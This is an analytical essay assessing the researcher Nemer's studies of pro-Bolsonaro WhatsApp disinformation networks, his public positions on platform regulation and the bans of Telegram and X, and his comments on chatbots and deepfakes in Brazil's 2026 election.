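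Nemer first called it the human infrastructure of fake news and later the human infrastructure of misinformation. In Portuguese, he and Marks call it an infrastructure of *desinformação*, or disinformation. "Disinformation" fits the stories that Influencers knowingly invented, but members who believed what they forwarded were spreading misinformation.

The study appears in his book, in a chapter called "Technology of the Oppressor". In Pagliarini's summary, WhatsApp let right-wing groups spread lies "under the guise of spontaneous, friendly communication".

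Nemer then developed the idea with William Marks of Harvard, first in a conference paper, Nemer and Marks (2023), in *Unraveling Disinformation*, and then in a chapter for a Cambridge University Press book. The 2025 article in the Brazilian journal Liinc em Revista is a Portuguese version of that chapter. They argue that the groups ran on heteromation. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use this term for systems that leave essential tasks to people, whose labour is often unpaid or unrecognised. Reddit, for example, relies on volunteers to moderate its forums. Nemer and Marks assign each level of the pyramid its own kinds of labour:

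| Members | Labour | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Influencers | Cognitive and creative: following politics and making memes to suit | Money, for many |
| Bolso-army | Communicative and organisational: promoting posts and running groups | Money, for many |
| Average Brazilians | Communicative and emotional: forwarding posts and showing enthusiasm | Approval, and keeping their place in the group |

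Former Bolso-army members told Nemer in 2019 that many Influencers and loyalists had received between R$380 and R$900 a week, or about US$100 to US$250. The top weekly rate was nearly as much as the monthly minimum wage of R$954. They also said businessmen had financed the network and that at least one adviser in Bolsonaro's government had been among those paid. Nemer and Marks do not say how many people Nemer interviewed, and they offer no payment records. The former members may have had inside knowledge, but they may also have wanted to discredit the movement.

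The concept of heteromation helps distinguish these groups from Twitter or Instagram. People in the groups recommended posts and removed some of them, which software does on those platforms. A campaign can therefore adapt to a platform without a ranked feed by recruiting more people.

The rest of the theory fits less well. For Ekbia and Nardi, communicative labour is something people do online for validation and self-promotion, and emotional labour means helping machines to care for people. Nemer and Marks say that the Bolso-army was not necessarily seeking validation or self-promotion, and they use the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's older definition of emotional labour, managing one's feelings to suit a role. They also list politicians as the beneficiaries and leave out WhatsApp's owner, although Ekbia and Nardi were largely concerned with companies that profit from their users' work. Supporters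 who deliver leaflets for a candidate also work unpaid and manage their feelings on the doorstep, so it isn't clear what calling the Bolso-army's work heteromation adds.

Writers on heteromation usually want such workers to get recognition or better pay. Nemer and Marks acknowledge that this makes little sense for people whose work probably harms society.

The contrast between people and algorithms is also too sharp. Evangelista and Bruno cite press reports that marketing agencies used software to classify group members as supporters, opponents or neutral and to choose what to send them, but they could not fully confirm that the campaign targeted voters this way. Folha also reported that businessmen had signed contracts worth up to US$3 million each for automated bulk messages. RioOnWatch's *How WhatsApp Turned Brazil’s 2018 Elections Upside-Down* explains that this was illegal because companies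 could not donate to campaigns, campaigns had to declare all their spending, and nobody could buy lists of phone numbers for the purpose. Software seems to have distributed at least some of the messages, and someone reading them inside a group would have had trouble telling which ones.

### After the election

Nemer stayed in the groups after Bolsonaro won. About ten months into the new presidency, he argued in a talk at the University of Virginia that WhatsApp was still radicalising right-wing Brazilians, largely out of public view. By then, Bolsonaro's supporters had split into factions that often competed.

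By July 2021, Nemer was in 73 groups on WhatsApp and Telegram. He told IHU Unisinos (2021) that groups tended to collapse, but that members first posted invitations to new ones, so the number he was in kept growing. He found the members' theories increasingly far-fetched and hateful, and said the members already had their stories ready for the 2022 election.

He may well be right that the movement became more extreme, but his way of finding groups would have made it look somewhat more extreme anyway. When a group collapses, its keenest members are the most likely to follow the invitation to the next one, while someone like Neuza is glad to be out. A researcher who follows the invitations will therefore meet more committed people each time, even if nobody changes their mind. To separate this effect from real changes in people's views, he would need to track the same individuals over several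 years.

### Did the groups help elect Bolsonaro?

In his 2021 Social Science Research Council essay, Nemer writes that the exact effect on the election is "hard to verify", but he calls it "undeniable" that the human infrastructure helped Bolsonaro become president. His evidence is what members said about themselves. His main example is Carlos, who told a group he had not planned to vote in the runoff until he learned that Brazil was under an imminent "socialist attack".

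Carlos may have been telling the truth. But according to Nemer and Marks, members of these groups displayed enthusiasm because they wanted the Bolso-army's approval and feared expulsion, and a conversion story would have pleased the Bolso-army. Many people who were put off by the groups also left, while those who were persuaded stayed. Neuza and Fátima saw similar material and were only irritated by it, and Nemer does not weigh their reactions against Carlos's.

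If "helped" means that the groups won Bolsonaro some votes, Carlos's case is nearly enough to prove it. But Bolsonaro took 55.13 percent of the valid votes in the runoff, a lead of about ten points. To have decided the result, the groups would have had to win over more than 5 percent of valid voters from Haddad, or bring out about twice that many people who would otherwise have stayed at home. An effect that large cannot be inferred from four groups with some 640 members.

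Mundim, Vasconcellos and Okado (2023) come closer in *Social Networks and Mobile Instant Messaging Services*, which uses a national survey of 2,506 voters taken after the runoff. Using Facebook or WhatsApp as a main source of political information almost doubled the odds of a first-round vote for Bolsonaro. Doubling the odds would raise a one-in-three chance of voting for him to one in two. The estimate allows for ideology, religion, education, dislike of the Workers' Party and other factors.

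The association is substantial, but it doesn't show which came first. People who already liked Bolsonaro had good reason to look for political news on WhatsApp, where his supporters were so active. The survey also asked only which medium and which social network people used most for political information, a measure that Mundim and colleagues call "overly simplistic". They still conclude that Bolsonaro could not have won without social networks and messaging apps, which goes further than their data, much as Nemer's "undeniable" does.

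Bolsonaro had other advantages. Brazil had been through a recession and a huge corruption scandal, for which many voters blamed the Workers' Party. The courts had kept its most popular politician, the former president Lula, out of the race, and Bolsonaro led the polls without him. Television comedy shows had been making Bolsonaro famous since 2011. But he won the first round with little more than 1 percent of the free broadcasting time that candidates receive, so he must have reached voters some other way.

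Nemer is also inconsistent about who ran the operation. He writes at the start of the Social Science Research Council essay that Bolsonaro's campaign "assembled" the human infrastructure, but adds in a footnote that he "cannot affirm" that this infrastructure was affiliated with Bolsonaro or his party. The footnote better reflects what he could see from inside four groups.

Evangelista and Bruno found a more direct link in press reports. AM4, a company hired by Bolsonaro's party, supplied material to 1,500 WhatsApp groups every day. Its founder said the company only selected content "created by supporters". If that is true, some of the material passed from ordinary supporters up to professionals, who then sent it back down to the groups. Nemer's pyramid does not account for that upward movement.

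## What has he argued in public about platforms, regulation and AI?

Nemer argues that technology companies will do little about disinformation and hate speech unless governments force them to. His view of how far governments should go has changed. In 2019 he wanted courts to act, in 2024 he said Brazil's most active judge had gone too far, and in 2025 he defended the courts again. He has said much less about AI, and most of it concerns elections.

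He wrote about pro-Bolsonaro WhatsApp groups in The Guardian during the 2018 campaign and has been a regular commentator since. His University of Virginia profile lists The Conversation, Tech Policy Press, The Intercept and El País among the outlets he has written for, along with Folha de S.Paulo, O Globo, UOL and CartaCapital in Brazil. Reporters and podcasters also ask him about a wide range of subjects. The Berkman Klein Center's list for 2022 includes a Financial Times story on quack Covid remedies and a podcast episode about the presidential election, "Demons, Freemasons, and cannibalism". He also gives keynotes, and he received his 2023 political science award for this sort of public work.

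Much of this record consists of quotes of a sentence or two that reporters chose to print. His essays and longer interviews are a better guide to what he thinks.

### Bans and where people go next

In September 2019, Reid asked him how well Google, Facebook and Twitter had dealt with hate speech and fake news. Nemer answered that they had been "more reactive than proactive" and had used free speech as an excuse. He based this on monitoring WhatsApp groups, where he saw false stories lead to defamation and violent speech. He thought the companies looked only for technical fixes to a problem that was also social. He wanted courts and police to enforce existing laws against violent hate speech, parents to watch what their children did online, and companies to keep removing radical figures and the spaces where they gathered.

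The same interview contains a good objection to removing them. Nemer said that bans by Facebook and Twitter had limited the influence of the right-wing provocateurs Milo Yiannopoulos and Alex Jones, but they still had thousands of followers on Telegram. Producers of false stories expected more bans and were already inviting people to join them on messaging apps. A ban therefore shrinks an audience and pushes the rest somewhere with less moderation. It may still be worthwhile, depending on how many people move and what they do there, but Nemer gave no before-and-after figures.

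Nemer (2022) described a similar move in Brazil. In *Social Networks and Elections in Times of Disinformation*, a March essay for the Washington Brazil Office, he wrote that WhatsApp's new limits on forwarding had made campaigners' work harder, so they had turned to Telegram. Telegram was on 60 percent of Brazilian mobile phones, and Bolsonaro's channel there had over a million followers. Telegram was also the only company that had ignored the electoral court's attempts to discuss disinformation, and prosecutors were considering asking for a temporary block on it. Nemer put the prosecutors' case sympathetically and attributed Bolsonaro's opposition to self-interest, but he did not explicitly say he wanted the block.

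Nemer ended the essay by warning that if Bolsonaro lost, the world should expect "an even more intense version" of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Bolsonaro was claiming without proof that the voting machines were fraudulent, and had said he might not accept the result.

Bolsonaro lost, and on 8 January 2023 his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília. The prediction was good, though Bolsonaro's earlier statements had already made it plausible. Whether the attack was "more intense" is debatable, because the crowd attacked three institutions instead of one, but on a Sunday, a week after Lula had taken office, when there was no transfer of power left to interrupt.

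### Who decides what comes down?

Less than three weeks after the March essay, Marks and Nemer (2022) were more ambivalent about moderation in *Telegram's Embrace of Contradiction*, written for the legal affairs site Lawfare. They pointed out that Ukrainians were using Telegram to organise resistance to Russia's invasion and that protesters in Hong Kong had also used it. The light moderation that helped both groups also helped Bolsonaro's propagandists. They wrote that what counts as dangerous speech often depends on social norms or "the whims of those in power".

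They did not recommend a policy, but their account suggests that blocking an app can work as a threat. By then the Supreme Court had blocked Telegram, though only for two days. The company explained that it had not been checking the right email address. Its chief executive, Pavel Durov, promised to monitor the 100 most popular channels in Brazil, which accounted for more than 95 percent of views of public messages there, but his promise did not cover private groups.

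Marks and Nemer were less convincing when they wrote that Telegram users could easily avoid hateful channels because no algorithm promoted them. They acknowledged that users might receive unwanted forwarded messages, but did not account for people like Neuza and Fátima, who received propaganda they had never looked for through their WhatsApp groups.

In May 2023, Google was lobbying against a Brazilian bill to curb fake news. The Berkman Klein Center's *Google draws backlash from Brazil with lobbying against ‘fake news’ bill* (2023) quotes Nemer telling the Financial Times that big technology companies were "playing hardball" because other countries might copy the bill. He was probably right about the motive, but that doesn't settle whether the bill was a good one.

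Christopher Hernandez-Roy and Michael McKenna, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, warned the same month that Brazil risked "cutting off free speech to spite disinformation". Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, quotes them as doubting that governments should make such rules at all. Their objection would apply even if Google's only motive were money. The lower house of Congress postponed its vote on the bill, and in April 2024 its speaker assigned a working group to start again.

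### The suspension of X

Nemer's clearest change of position came with the suspension of X, formerly Twitter, on 30 August 2024. X had 24.3 million users in Brazil the year before, according to Lawfare. Its owner, Elon Musk, had ignored orders from Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court to remove accounts and had then closed the company's Brazilian office. Moraes blocked the whole platform and threatened people who got around the block with fines of nearly US$9,000 a day, more than the average Brazilian earns in a year.

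The New York Times' *How Brazil’s experiment fighting fake news led to a ban on X* presents Nemer as a worried defender of the judge Alexandre de Moraes. "I was someone who was very on his side," he said. Berkman Klein Center's *Why Brazil Banned X* (2024) quotes his complaint that Moraes had set up "a permanent state of exception". A state of exception suspends the ordinary rules during an emergency, and Nemer thought a permanent one was bad for any democracy. He may still have supported Moraes's earlier orders, since emergency powers could have been justified around the 2022 election but not two years later.

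Human Rights Watch (2024) objected more specifically that the judge's leaked decisions did not discuss the rights of X's users, so it was unclear whether he had considered if a national shutdown was necessary or proportionate. The judge withdrew a ban on downloading virtual private networks, which let people reach blocked sites, but kept the fine for using one to reach X. X returned in October 2024 after complying with the court and paying its fines. As with Telegram, the block got the company to comply, but most of the people who lost access had done nothing wrong.

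### Technofeudalism

When Nemer returned to the dispute in March 2025, he criticised only Musk. In *Threats to Democracy in Brazil*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Nemer (2025) called Musk's defiance "nothing less than an assault on Brazilian sovereignty" and did not mention the permanent state of exception. He had earlier said, in a remark carried by The Washington Times, that Musk needs far-right politicians to protect his platform from regulation.

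The two positions are compatible, because a company can have a duty to obey a court that is using its powers badly. But the first demand in the essay is that platforms respect national regulations and judicial decisions. Given what he had said about Moraes, it is a large omission that the essay offers no way to tell a proper order from an excessive one.

The essay's main idea is technofeudalism, a term Nemer takes from the French economist Cédric Durand. Nemer argues that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have become like feudal lords because they own the places where other people trade and talk, and collect rent in fees or personal data. In Brazil, he says, the results include insecure work for companies such as Uber and iFood and a government that depends on foreign cloud and payment systems.

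The comparison with feudalism works better for cloud services, which are hard to leave, than for social media. Serfs could not simply move to another manor, but Nemer himself says Bolsonaro's campaigners moved to Telegram when WhatsApp became less convenient.

He also argues that the companies promote an absolute version of free speech because outrage is profitable, although even US law restricts incitement and defamation. This is a fair reply to anyone who opposes all limits, but it doesn't address Human Rights Watch's complaint that one order was too broad.

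Nemer's call in the essay for more transparency about algorithms also fits awkwardly with his research. The essay describes the Brasília attack as the culmination of "algorithmically amplified disinformation", but his best-known finding is that people amplified disinformation on WhatsApp without a ranking algorithm. Facebook, YouTube and X do rank posts, so algorithms may well have contributed to the attack, but the essay gives no evidence of how much. Publishing the details of a ranking system would not have affected the four groups he studied.

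Nemer also misstates the law when he says that Article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, "holds platforms responsible for illegal content". When he wrote, the article mainly protected platforms, because in most cases they were liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled this protection partly unconstitutional and made platforms liable without a court order in more cases. The change was close to what Nemer had asked for, but the court made it after Congress had failed to agree on a bill.

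He also calls for stricter penalties for fake news campaigns, rights for gig workers, media literacy programmes, and public investment in national cloud services, independent platforms and local AI development. The investment would make Brazil less dependent on American companies, but it could also give more power to whoever governs next. Nemer warns in the same essay about authoritarian leaders who use digital tools to suppress dissent, but he does not explain how to prevent them from controlling a public platform.

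### AI

Nemer does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or Brazil's AI bill. The University of Virginia lab he co-leads has published a collection of 34 essays subtitled "Resisting AI and Techno-solutionism", but that is weak evidence of his own views.

His most direct comments on AI date from February 2026, eight months before Brazil's presidential election. mundo1phone's *How will chatbots and AI-generated content influence the 2026 elections in Brazil?* (2026), apparently an English translation of a Brazilian news report, quotes him on chatbots and deepfakes. He worries that people trust chatbots' answers even though the systems are opaque. People expect arguments on social media, he says, but usually think of a chatbot as neutral. He had made a similar complaint about Google's search results in his book on favelas.

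His example is an Oxford study in which ChatGPT attributed less intelligence to Brazilians from the North and Northeast. That prejudice is worrying, but the study doesn't show that a chatbot would describe a north-eastern candidate unfairly. Researchers could test this by asking a chatbot about two candidates who differ only in their home state. OpenAI says its internal tests found signs of political bias in less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers, although a test for party bias might well miss regional bias.

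In March 2026 the electoral court banned chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates, even when a user asks. The next month, The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that chatbots were still answering such questions. Nemer's worry would have remained even if they had fully complied, because a chatbot can describe a candidate in a slanted way without recommending anyone.

He was especially concerned about deepfake videos of voting machines failing, which could damage trust in the whole election. According to a summary by the MPF, the federal prosecution service, electoral rules prohibit campaign material that uses fabricated content to spread disinformation that could harm the integrity of the election.

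Nemer also expected candidates and their supporters to use more AI. This was likely, since Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) had just reported a 308 percent rise in such content. By the eve of the October runoff, the fact-checking agency Lupa had counted 1,423 AI-made election posts since mid-August, 54 percent of them unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). One supporter of Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair's son and the far-right candidate, had invented "Dona Maria", an elderly Black woman who complained about the Workers' Party. Panamerican Dispatch's *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (2026) reported that one of her Instagram accounts had 730,000 followers by April.

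These numbers are not evidence that AI changed anyone's vote, and Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, thinks people exaggerate its influence. In an interview with BBC News Brasil (Braun, 2026, *Por que impacto da IA em eleições pode estar sendo exagerado*), Simon argues that the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention, and AI does not give people more time to pay attention. He also argues that false stories mostly reach people who already want to believe them, and who can find plenty of such stories online without AI.

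The point about attention is less persuasive for chatbots, because someone who asks one about a candidate is already paying attention. In an experiment described by mundo1phone, chatbots arguing for the rival candidate moved American voters' preferences by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers had set up those chatbots to persuade, while Nemer is worried about ordinary ones that seem neutral.

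Simon's argument is stronger against Nemer's fear of deepfakes, because Bolsonaro's movement had plenty of false material without them. Fake videos of faulty voting machines were circulating in the WhatsApp groups in 2018, and the 2023 attack took place before convincing AI video was widely available. But a video that only confirms what people believe can still be dangerous if it helps bring them onto the streets. The crowd in Brasília had presumably voted for Bolsonaro already, so a study that measured only changed votes would miss any effect on them.
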